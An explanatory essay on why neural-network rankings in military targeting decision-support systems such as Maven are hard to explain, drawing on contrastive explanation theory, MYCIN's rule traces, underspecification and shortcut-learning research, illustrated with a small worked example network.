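# Explaining why a neural network chose one targeting option over another

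## What a targeting system stores and what a network computes

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, for instance to help air-defence crews detect objects in the sky. More recently they have added neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted by training on example data. When such a system ranks one possible target above another, it can readily display what it has stored about both: position, sensor readings, a confidence score and the version of the model. The database doesn't contain a reason for the ranking, so anyone who wants one has to reconstruct it from the long calculation that produced the ranking.

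### Where a network's scores enter

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by what they mainly do. Descriptive systems collect, organise and present data. Predictive systems include the US National Security Agency's Skynet programme, which reportedly analysed Pakistani mobile-phone records and scored each person, giving high scores to suspected terrorist couriers. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Many systems do more than one of these things, and none of these functions strictly requires a neural network. One of the review's examples, software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, needs only a formula.

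The Maven Smart System is the leading American case. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, calls it "an AI-based decision-support system". A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

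The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents; one American command's version had 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search live video for potential targets and label them, and each one appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a detected target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces available to strike it, which the user can compare by time, distance and fuel.

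The first of these steps clearly uses neural networks. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models, said in remarks published by The Cipher Brief that the agency sends collected data through the models and runs "inference", which means running a trained network on new data, to produce detections. It is less clear how much the later steps use neural networks. CSIS does not specify what sort of algorithm ranks the strike options, and an ordinary formula could handle distance and fuel. Nadibaidze and colleagues do list nominating and prioritising targets among the tasks for which militaries can use AI. Maven also includes large language models, which are neural networks too, and a former chief technology officer of the programme, cited by CSIS, said that they can help analysts develop courses of action.

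A network's output usually includes a number. The satellite company Planet, whose civilian service finds objects such as ships in its images, gives every detection a score between 0.3 and 1 and tells customers that the score indicates how likely the detection is to be correct. Once a program has saved that score, it becomes a stored attribute, a value that the system can look up, like a time or a position. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detections flowing into multiple other platforms. A receiving program can read the label and score that reach it, but the calculation behind them normally stays in the system that performed it.

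### How a network turns inputs into scores

A neural network computes many small sums, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It passes the total through a simple function, often max(0, z), which keeps a positive total z and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces one score for each option. The layers in between are called "hidden" because they are neither inputs nor outputs, but an engineer with access to the program can print every number in them.

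An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, shows all of this. It compares two options, A and B, and receives four inputs on a scale from 0 to 1:

- x1 = 0.9, the clarity of the radar picture
- x2 = 0.8, the clarity of the heat image
- x3 = 0.7, how closely the ground around option A resembles the ground in the training images
- x4 = 0.8, how well the outline of option A matches the outline of the kind of object sought

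It has one hidden layer with two units:

h1 = x1 + x2 = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7

h2 = max(0, 2·x3 − 1) = max(0, 0.4) = 0.4

The last layer turns these activations into two scores:

A = 2·h1 + h2 = 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8

B = 2·h1 + 0.2 = 3.4 + 0.2 = 3.6

A has the higher score, so the program recommends A. The score margin, which is the chosen option's score minus the alternative's, is 0.2. A standard formula, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities. For two options, it depends only on the margin, and gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%. This is A's share of the total that the network divides between A and B. Only a check against known cases can show whether options that receive 55% are right 55% of the time.

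This network has twelve weights and four constants, several of which are zero. Both weights on the outline match, x4, are zero, so x4 appears in neither hidden unit's formula.

The weights are given here, but in a real network they come from training, which typically begins with random values. The training procedure takes an example for which people have supplied the right answer, runs it through the network and measures how far the output is from that answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands or millions of repetitions, the errors are usually much smaller. Developers then test the network by freezing the weights, running examples that were not used in training, and counting how often the network is right.

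Producing the right answers, or labels, takes a lot of human work. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people labelled, catalogued and curated data for Maven at the start, and NGA has since planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, probably over several years. A label records what is in a picture but not how the labeller could tell, whether from the outline, the shadow or the road nearby. Training therefore rewards any weights that reproduce the labels, whether or not those weights rely on the cues the labellers used.

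### Looking up, tracing and explaining

Suppose that the invented network sits inside a decision-support system, and that its operator sees a screen like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Recommended option | A |
| Probability | A 55%, B 45% |
| Score | A 3.8, B 3.6 |
| Radar clarity | 0.9 |
| Heat-image clarity | 0.8 |
| Ground resemblance, option A | 0.7 |
| Outline match, option A | 0.8 |
| Model version | 2.3 |
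| Time of images | 09:14 |

Every line on the screen is accurate, but the outline match had no effect on the scores. They would have been 3.8 and 3.6 whether the outline match was 0 or 1. An operator who wonders why A came first will probably still settle on the outline match, because its value is high and it describes the object itself, while the other readings describe the quality of the pictures or the ground nearby. The screen doesn't show h1 and h2, the two numbers that would help an engineer find out that the outline match had no effect, and few operators could do much with them if it did.

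There are three quite different things that the operator might ask of such a system, and the word "why" can blur them.

The simplest is to look up a stored attribute, such as the radar clarity or the time the sensor took the image. Real systems store many such attributes. Military video often carries data about detected objects in a format called MISB ST 0903. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a software vendor's list of the fields its product can read, includes a time stamp, the source sensor, the frame number, the corners of the box around each target, a priority and a confidence level. The software retrieves the value, and the answer is right if it matches the record.

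The operator might instead want to know which inputs, and which version of which model, led to the recommendation. Writers on autonomous weapons call a process traceable if someone can link certain outputs to certain inputs. In practice, the link also has to cover the data and the model version. The video format partly supports this. A validation rule in ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* checks that a target's algorithm reference matches an algorithm definition elsewhere in the same data, so a later reader can find out which program made the detection.

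Keeping that link intact takes effort when the software changes often. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed much of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, worked with at least 21 companies in 90-day cycles of development and testing, according to Probasco. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and the developers revised it. The same image might well have received a different score before and after such a revision. If the record omits the model version, nobody can later rerun the model that produced the recommendation an officer saw.

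An engineer who has the network's version and inputs can rerun it. The invented network will return 3.8 and 3.6 every time. This is useful because it shows that nobody has altered the record and that the right program was running, but it doesn't answer the operator's original question. The trace includes all four inputs because the network received all four, even though the outline match made no difference.

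In the same literature, a process is explainable if it is traceable and someone can also give the link between input and output a "semantic expression", meaning a description in words that make sense to a person, beyond the bare quantities. A traceable process may therefore not be explainable. For the operator, the useful question is usually why the network chose A (the "fact") rather than B (the "foil"), and an answer would have to identify what separated the two.

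A longer list of evidence does not explain how a system reached a score. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an analyst whose software has rated a man seven out of ten for likely membership of an opposing army, where seven is the threshold. The system has logged the social media posts, phone calls and trips near a base behind the rating, and the analyst has three minutes to review them. With three hours, the analyst could check whether each post and call was genuine, but still would not know which of them had raised the rating from six to seven, or whether any single one had. The story is invented and was written by critics of military AI, but the same problem exists in any system that lists what went into a score without showing how the parts combined.

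### Programs that could read back their rules

Some earlier programs could explain themselves fairly well. The best documented is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules the team collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints Rule 9 in full. In rough paraphrase, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is Neisseria. The team built all the rules from about 60 basic expressions and gave each expression an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence.

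MYCIN also kept a record of its work, the "history tree", which listed each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. Scott and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established, including that the organism is rod-shaped, and prints Rule 37, under which an infection from outside the hospital would point to a particular family of bacteria. The user can then ask HOW the program established any of those facts. It cites Rule 27 for one of them, and for the gram stain it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

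MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, such as that an organism was Neisseria. It looked for the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported why they had not applied.

MYCIN could explain its diagnoses this way because the rules it printed were the same rules it had run. The team at first wrote the part of the program that selected drugs as ordinary code, and while it stayed in that form, MYCIN could not justify its choice of treatment as it justified a diagnosis. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, recounts how William Clancey, one of the developers, worked on moving that code into rules so that the explanation routines could use it.

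Even a perfect rule trace could not show why a rule holds. Rule 9 connects a stain and a shape to a name, but does not include the biology behind the connection. The MYCIN team called the missing part "support knowledge", and found its absence most damaging when the user was a student who did not already know the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this model can justify them. A physician therefore had to judge whether MYCIN's rules were sound, but MYCIN could report which rules had led to its advice, which is much more than the screen for option A provides.

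A trained network can be as predictable and as fully recorded as a rule-based system, so neither property explains the difference between them. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that rule-based systems consistently give the same output for the same input, but a trained network with frozen weights generally does too. An engineer could also log every multiplication in the invented network: 0.9 times 1, plus 0.8 times 1, makes 1.7, and so on down to 3.8. That log would be as complete as MYCIN's history tree.

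A condition in a MYCIN rule, such as "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg", has a meaning because a person wrote it to have one. No one assigned a meaning to the activation h2 = 0.4, which is computed from the inputs and the weights leading into that unit. An engineer can put it into words here only because the unit depends on a single input that already has a name. In a trained network, a hidden unit may depend on hundreds of units in the previous layer, which depend on others in turn, back to pixels that have no particular meaning on their own. MYCIN also reached each conclusion through the few rules that applied to the case, whereas an image network typically passes every picture through the same millions of weights, with no short list of steps specific to that picture.

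The invented example is also easier to interpret than a network that works directly on images. Outline match is one of the example's inputs, so anyone who reads its formulas can see that it carries no weight. An image network has no such input, so people have to find out by experiment whether it responds to an object's outline, the ground around it or some mixture of the two.

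## What the question "why this rather than that" asks for

A question such as "why did the program recommend A?" is usually incomplete. *A conversational model of causal explanation*, by the psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that the answer depends on the unspoken alternative. One of Hilton's examples is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the number of people who would have died in an island-by-island campaign. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. The war with Japan was a necessary condition for the bombing, but it doesn't explain why the United States chose the bomb over a conventional campaign,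 because the two countries would have been at war either way.

### The Difference Condition

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposes a rule for answering such questions, which he calls the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, provided Jones never had syphilis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not.

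David Lewis's earlier account, which is easy to confuse with this one, holds that the explanation must be something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. For instance, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain the choice. The same mistake is easy to make with a ranked list of targets. A display might show the operator that the sensors had a sharp picture of option A, but that does not explain why A ranked above option B if the picture of B was equally sharp.

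Lipton admits that the rule is unfinished. In particular, it does not settle which differences to cite when the fact and the foil differ in several ways, some of which make the fact more likely and others less likely, as is normal in a network with thousands of inputs.

### Two questions about option A

The small invented network from the previous section shows how much the foil matters. If the operator asks why A scored as high as 3.8, the answer is mostly that the pictures are clear. Radar clarity adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the score, heat-image clarity adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the ground around A adds only 0.4.

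If the operator asks why A scored higher than B, the relevant quantity is the score margin:

A − B = (2·h1 + h2) − (2·h1 + 0.2) = h2 − 0.2 = 0.2

The term 2·h1, which contains everything that radar and heat clarity contribute, cancels. Both readings could fall to zero and A would still lead by 0.2. The remaining terms are h2, which depends only on how closely the ground around A resembles the ground in the training images, and a constant of 0.2 in B's favour. The two inputs that contribute most to A's score therefore do not help answer "why A rather than B?"

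Larger networks allow the same subtraction. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply it to a classifier's last layer, which usually has one row of weights for each option. Subtracting the foil's row from the fact's row gives the single direction in the final activations that separates the two options. In the invented network, A's row is (2, 1) and B's is (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) and h1 disappears. The subtraction is exact, but in a real network it gives a combination of unnamed activations, and someone still has to find out which input features produced them.

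### Miller's definition

The computer scientist Tim Miller did much to bring this theory into AI. His survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people select an explanation from a set of causes by looking at the difference between fact and foil. Miller later wrote a formal definition of contrastive explanation. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) restates and tests it.

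The definition uses a structural causal model, M, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value from the others. A context, u, fixes the outside conditions. M[W←w] is the model after someone has set the variables W to the values w by hand. An event X=x is a cause of another event if both happened, if changing X would have prevented the other event (perhaps while some other variables stayed at their actual values), and if no smaller part of X=x would do. The fact is φ and the foil is ψ. A contrastive cause is then a pair, ⟨X=x, X=x′⟩, consisting of an actual value and an alternative one, that meets five conditions:

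| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| X=x is part of a cause of φ in (M, u) | The actual value helped to bring about the fact. |
| (M, u) ⊨ ¬ψ | The foil did not happen. |
| For some non-empty set W and values w, X=x′ is part of a cause of ψ in (M[W←w], u) | After some change to the model, the alternative value would help to bring about the foil. |
| xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′ for every Xᵢ in X | Every variable cited differs between the two cases. This is Lipton's condition. |
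| ⟨X=x, X=x′⟩ is maximal | The pair includes everything that can be added without breaking the other conditions. |

The invented network fits this scheme if φ is "the program recommends A" and ψ is "the program recommends B". The pair ⟨x3=0.7, x3=0.5⟩ qualifies because changing the ground resemblance from 0.7 to 0.5 changes the recommendation. At 0.7, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.6. At 0.5, h2 is zero, so A scores 3.4 and B still scores 3.6. Radar clarity cannot be part of the pair, since no value of it would change which option comes first.

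Miller turns a contrastive cause into a contrastive explanation by adding K, the set of contexts that the person receiving the explanation considers possible. The person must already know that the fact happened and the foil did not, which means (M, u) ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ for every u in K. The pair must be a contrastive cause, in a looser sense that allows superfluous parts, in every context in K where X=x holds, and no smaller pair may meet this condition. Finally, X=x must be true in some contexts in K and false in others, with a matching requirement for X=x′, so that the explanation tells the person something new.

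That last requirement doesn't fit a targeting display well. In McAreavey and Liu's version, K contains different possible contexts but only one model, so it describes someone who understands how the network works but doesn't know what the sensors recorded. The operator is in the opposite position, able to see the 0.7 on the screen but not knowing what the network does with it.

McAreavey and Liu found a different fault in Miller's definition. In one of their examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilt benzine. The person asking knows that lightning struck, and also knows that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine. Miller's definition allows one to explain why there was a fire rather than no fire by saying that nobody dropped a match, rather than that somebody did. McAreavey and Liu call this explanation "seemingly nonsensical"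 and trace it to the older definition of non-contrastive explanation on which Miller built. Their two repaired versions use newer definitions and exclude it. Both versions still compare a fact with a foil, but anyone who claims that a program produces "causal contrastive explanations" needs to specify which definition of a cause it uses.

### Which foil the operator has in mind

The operator's foil may be B, the network's only other output, but the operator could also be asking why the program recommended anything at all. The explanation would then be that the developers designed the network without an output for "neither", so one option comes first unless the two tie.

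Suppose the developers add a rule that the program recommends nothing unless a score reaches 3. If radar clarity had been 0.4, the scores would have been 2.8 and 2.6, and the program would have recommended nothing. Changing the ground around A could not have prevented a recommendation, because B would still have scored 3.6. Under this rule, radar clarity explains why the program made a recommendation at all, and the ground explains why it recommended A rather than B.

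People also compare an outcome with what they expected. Suppose the original network, without the new rule, has a third option, C, whose score is h1 + 1.5, or 3.2. The operator expected C to come first and asks "why A?" The program compares A with the runner-up, B, and answers that the ground around A resembled the training images. This correctly explains why A beat B, but the operator will probably take it as the reason C lost. But with a ground resemblance of zero, A would have scored 3.4 and still beaten C. A radar clarity of 0.2 would have put C first, by 2.5 to A's 2.4.

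The program's answer was accurate, but it used a different foil from the operator's. Jacovi and colleagues warn about this mismatch in explanations of neural networks generally. A program can avoid it by stating the foil in its answer, and preferably by letting the operator choose one. Comparing the top option with the runner-up is a convenient default because the program can always identify the runner-up, but often can't identify the option the operator expected.

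Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation needs a foil. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, describes two apparently incompatible positions on how contrastive and non-contrastive explanations are related. A ranking avoids most of that dispute because ranking one option first already involves comparing it with others.

### Three questions in the word "why"

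Even when everyone agrees that B is the foil, "why A rather than B?" can mean quite different things:

- What made the network prefer A, in the sense of giving it a higher score?
- What in the world would justify preferring A?
- Why did training produce a network with that preference?

The ground around A caused the invented network to prefer it. To justify the preference, someone would need evidence that A is the kind of object sought and B is not, and would have to show that acting on the preference is permitted. The question about training is how the weights came to be what they are, and the answer may be that most of the training pictures showed the object on one kind of ground.

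The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to separate the network's present behaviour from its history. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015), a paper about society, recounts his example of Clyde, who stands up when the Queen enters a room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why Clyde stood at that moment. The structuring cause is the etiquette that the Queen's subjects follow, which explains why her entrance makes Clyde stand rather than clap or take off a hat. In a network, the inputs trigger a particular output, and training shaped the process that connects them.

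Jacovi and colleagues studied a civilian language model, a version of RoBERTa that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Some pairs have high word overlap, meaning that every content word in the second sentence also appears in the first. When the researchers removed information about overlap from the model's internal representation, the probability of "entailment" relative to "neutral" fell by 0.433, out of a maximum of 1. Relative to "contradiction", it fell by only 0.006. Overlap was therefore a large part of why the model chose entailment rather than neutral, but almost no part of why it chose entailment rather than contradiction.

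Word overlap doesn't justify the answer. "The dog bit the man" contains every word of "the man bit the dog" but does not entail it. In the development data, people had labelled 63.7% of the overlapping pairs as entailment, 29.6% as contradiction and 6.7% as neutral, so a model could gain accuracy by learning to associate overlap with entailment. Yet the model hardly used overlap to choose between entailment and contradiction, even though entailment was more than twice as common among these pairs. Counts in the data can suggest why a preference arose, but they do not establish what a particular network learned.

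### Explanation and justification

An explanation identifies the causes of a choice and is correct if those causes operated, whereas a justification gives reasons in favour of the choice, which someone has to judge against a standard such as accuracy, law or morality. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports a point by the computer scientist Ed Felten that distinguishes the two. People may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with a legal or moral code.

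Explanation and justification can occur separately. The ground around A fully explains the ranking but may not justify it at all. The outline match of 0.8 might help justify preferring A, since it concerns the object itself, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because the network gave it no weight. If A turns out to be the object sought, the recommendation was correct, but the network still based it on the ground. An operator who knows only that the recommendation was correct might trust the program the next time similar ground surrounds something else.

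When people make decisions, the cause and the justification are often the same, which may be why the word "why" covers both. In Hilton's example of the atomic bomb, the lives that would have been lost in a conventional campaign appear both as a cause of the decision and as the argument for it. The same consideration can be both because officials can weigh an argument and act on it. In the network, the activation h2 = 0.4 raised A's score by 0.4, but someone must judge separately whether that was a good reason to prefer A.

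### What a contrast leaves out

The case for contrastive explanation is largely practical. A complete account of why a company hired someone would include the fact that the person applied. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the answer to "why hire this person rather than not?" can leave this out, since a rejection would also have required an application. Similarly, if the question is why the company preferred one candidate to another with the same degree, the answer can leave out the degree. For a network with millions of weights, omissions like these may be necessary to make an explanation readable and useful.

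Lipton gives a deeper reason. A full explanation of an event would show that it had to happen, which is very difficult outside idealised systems. A contrastive explanation only has to be sufficient given everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". A contrastive explanation can also be more useful than a full one. If a car belches black smoke, many causes of the smoke are also causes of the engine running normally, and removing one of them might stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

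However, holding unnoticed similarities fixed can hide an error in one of them. Suppose the radar clarity was really 0.3 but a fault recorded it as 0.9, making both scores 1.2 too high. The correct scores would be 2.6 and 2.4, and the margin would still be 0.2. Neither the contrastive explanation nor A's probability of 55% would reveal the fault. The explanation would be word for word the same, and the probability would not change because it depends only on the margin.

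Haslanger describes a similar problem with questions about people. In an example by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it. The answer to why Mary rather than Bob got the A is that Mary wrote the best exam, which leaves the one-A rule unexamined. Haslanger takes another example from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, in which a couple, Lisa and Larry, have a child and cannot afford childcare. Asking why Lisa quit her job rather than Larry quitting his directs attention to differences between them, such as the lower pay women can expect. The lack of affordable childcare affects both parents, so it becomes the obvious subject only if the question is why Lisa quit rather than finding someone to look after the child.

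Much like the teacher's rule, a ranking will put some option first even if none is any good. Changing the foil can bring some of the shared causes back into the explanation. Under the rule that a score must reach 3, asking why the program recommended A rather than nothing would direct attention to radar clarity, and someone might then check the reading and find the fault. But if A and B both came from an outdated list of candidates and neither should have been on it, no comparison of the network's scores would expose the mistake, because it happened before the network received its inputs.

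## Why extensive training and testing do not reveal the reason

Developers may train a network on millions of labelled examples and test it on thousands more, and they usually know a lot about how often it is right. The records generally don't show why it ranked option A above option B, because training and testing check only the network's answers. Two networks can give equally good answers while relying on quite different features of the input.

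### What training and testing measure

Training looks for weights that make the average error small. Suppose there are n training examples, and ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the right answer y. Training tries to reduce

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The average error depends only on the network's outputs and the right answers, so two sets of weights that produce the same outputs have the same average error. A log of every training adjustment would show only that raising a certain weight slightly had reduced the error on some batch of examples. It would not show what that weight contributes when the network later compares A with B.

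*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that testing on unseen examples guarantees a network's average performance on future cases from the same source as the training data. For example, if developers draw 1,000 cases at random from that source and the network gets 950 right, its accuracy on such cases is very probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%. But the test can't show which of the next 1,000 cases the network will get wrong, or what led to any one of its correct answers.

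*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations of how a model trains and generalises from explanations of why it made a particular prediction. A test score helps answer questions about generalisation, but an operator who asks why the model ranked option A first is asking about a particular prediction.

### Two networks with the same test score

The small invented network puts A first when h2 is greater than 0.2. Since h2 = max(0, 2·x3 − 1), this happens when x3, the ground resemblance, is above 0.6. Call this the ground network. Now suppose that another training run, starting from different random weights, produces a network that is identical except for one line:

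h2 = max(0, 2·x4 − 1)

Here x4 is the outline match, which the ground network ignores. This outline network puts A first when x4 is above 0.6.

Suppose also that in every test case x3 and x4 are either both above 0.6 or both below it. That could easily happen if all the pictures of the object sought came from the same stretch of ground. The two networks then agree on every test case and have exactly the same accuracy. With radar clarity at 0.9 and heat-image clarity at 0.8, as before, they give these results:

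| Ground resemblance (x3) | Outline match (x4) | Ground network | Outline network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | A, by 3.8 to 3.6 | A, by 4.0 to 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | B, by 3.6 to 3.4 | B, by 3.6 to 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | B, by 3.6 to 3.4 | A, by 4.0 to 3.6 |

The last row describes an object with the right outline on unfamiliar ground. The test data contain no such case, so the test cannot distinguish the networks. Adding a million more images like the earlier ones would not help, but adding a few in which the ground and the outline supported different answers would.

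In the first row, the networks recommend the same option with slightly different scores. Someone with both networks could notice the difference, but developers often have only one finished network, and both answers count as correct on an accuracy test.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the usual test. They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues show two such pairs that fit the same early data but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

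### Equally accurate networks in practice

The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large set of civilian photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the test images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Copies of a larger network with much more preliminary training reached 86.2% accuracy and disagreed less, but they still differed on 6% of the ImageNet test images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

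Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the copies used different features, since small random differences can tip a close decision. A language experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing that the copies had different reasons. The researchers trained copies of BERT, a civilian language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the copies on sentences whose wording settled the right answer, and measured how closely each copy's answers followed the actual share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some copies apparently relied on the stereotype much more than others despite their similar test scores.

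Networks for reading photographs of the retina also diverged when the camera changed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten that differed only in some of their random starting weights. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability clearly differed on a fifth type.

Later studies looked more directly at what equally accurate networks rely on. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 image networks and kept those within a margin of at most three percentage points of the group's best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small civilian pictures, up to about half of the test images received conflicting answers from at least two of the remaining networks. This is a strict measure, because one network that differs from the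 rest is enough to count an image as disputed. On simpler pictures of clothing, the figure was typically below 20%.

Apicella and colleagues also compared attributions, which divide a score among the inputs, for pairs of networks that gave the same answer. The inputs that received the most credit often differed between the two networks. The researchers caution that this is evidence of different reasons but not proof of different internal mechanisms.

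The disagreement was greater in a study of driving scenes by Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), *Rashomon in the Streets*. They trained 116 neural networks to predict a car's action from the positions and movements of the objects around it, and kept the 32 that performed nearly as well as the best. For each scene, they ranked 45 features by their importance to each network. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.07 overall and 0.14 for correct predictions. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since W covers the whole ranking and the order of features that hardly matter may be close to random. But W reached 0.32 and 0.40 for simpler models built from decision trees, compared over a similar number of features.

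These results limit what a test score can justify. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability", which Black, Raghavan and Barocas coined for cases where one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant. The refused applicant can reasonably object that accuracy does not explain the refusal. Similarly, if the ground network picks B and an equally accurate outline network picks A, their accuracy is no reason to prefer either option. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how many distinct models fit a problem and using the result to decide how far to trust any one of them.

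### Shortcuts in pictures of vehicles

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Because of underspecification, training can return a network that uses a shortcut even if a better network would have scored equally well. But sometimes the shortcut improves the score, so training favours it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink was a very good predictor in those photographs, but it would be missing from a new patient's skin.

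Researchers have studied shortcuts in military data for about two decades using MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99.1% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings in every image, leaving a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained and tested on these strips still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

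This shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. It doesn't prove that the original network used that information, because Shaya trained a new network for the strips. Shaya also recounts an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues tested a network already trained on whole images. Removing the ground cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% from masking the vehicle. Some of that drop may have occurred because an image with no ground looked unlike anything in the training data.

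Shaya found stronger evidence by changing the scene. The network trained on images of 40 types of civilian vehicle standing on sandstone and bare soil, and its accuracy was 96.8% on other images from those scenes. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, its accuracy fell to 22.8%. A second network, given only a square around each vehicle, reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so the wider background had caused some of the first network's errors. It was evidently not the whole problem, because the second network had reached 94.7% in the familiar scenes. The square also left some ground visible around most vehicles.

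An ordinary test on MSTAR would miss the shortcut because the test images contain it too. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through a separate analysis, which found that background correlations normally hide the networks' reliance on the background.

### The tank legend

The best-known story about a shortcut is probably untrue. In a common version, researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army, using photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network correctly classified photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

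*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which contradict one another on almost every detail. The tanks are American or Soviet, the tank photographs were taken on sunny days or cloudy ones, and in some versions the clue is the time of day or how the film was developed. None leads back to an original report. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without using that word, as *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out.

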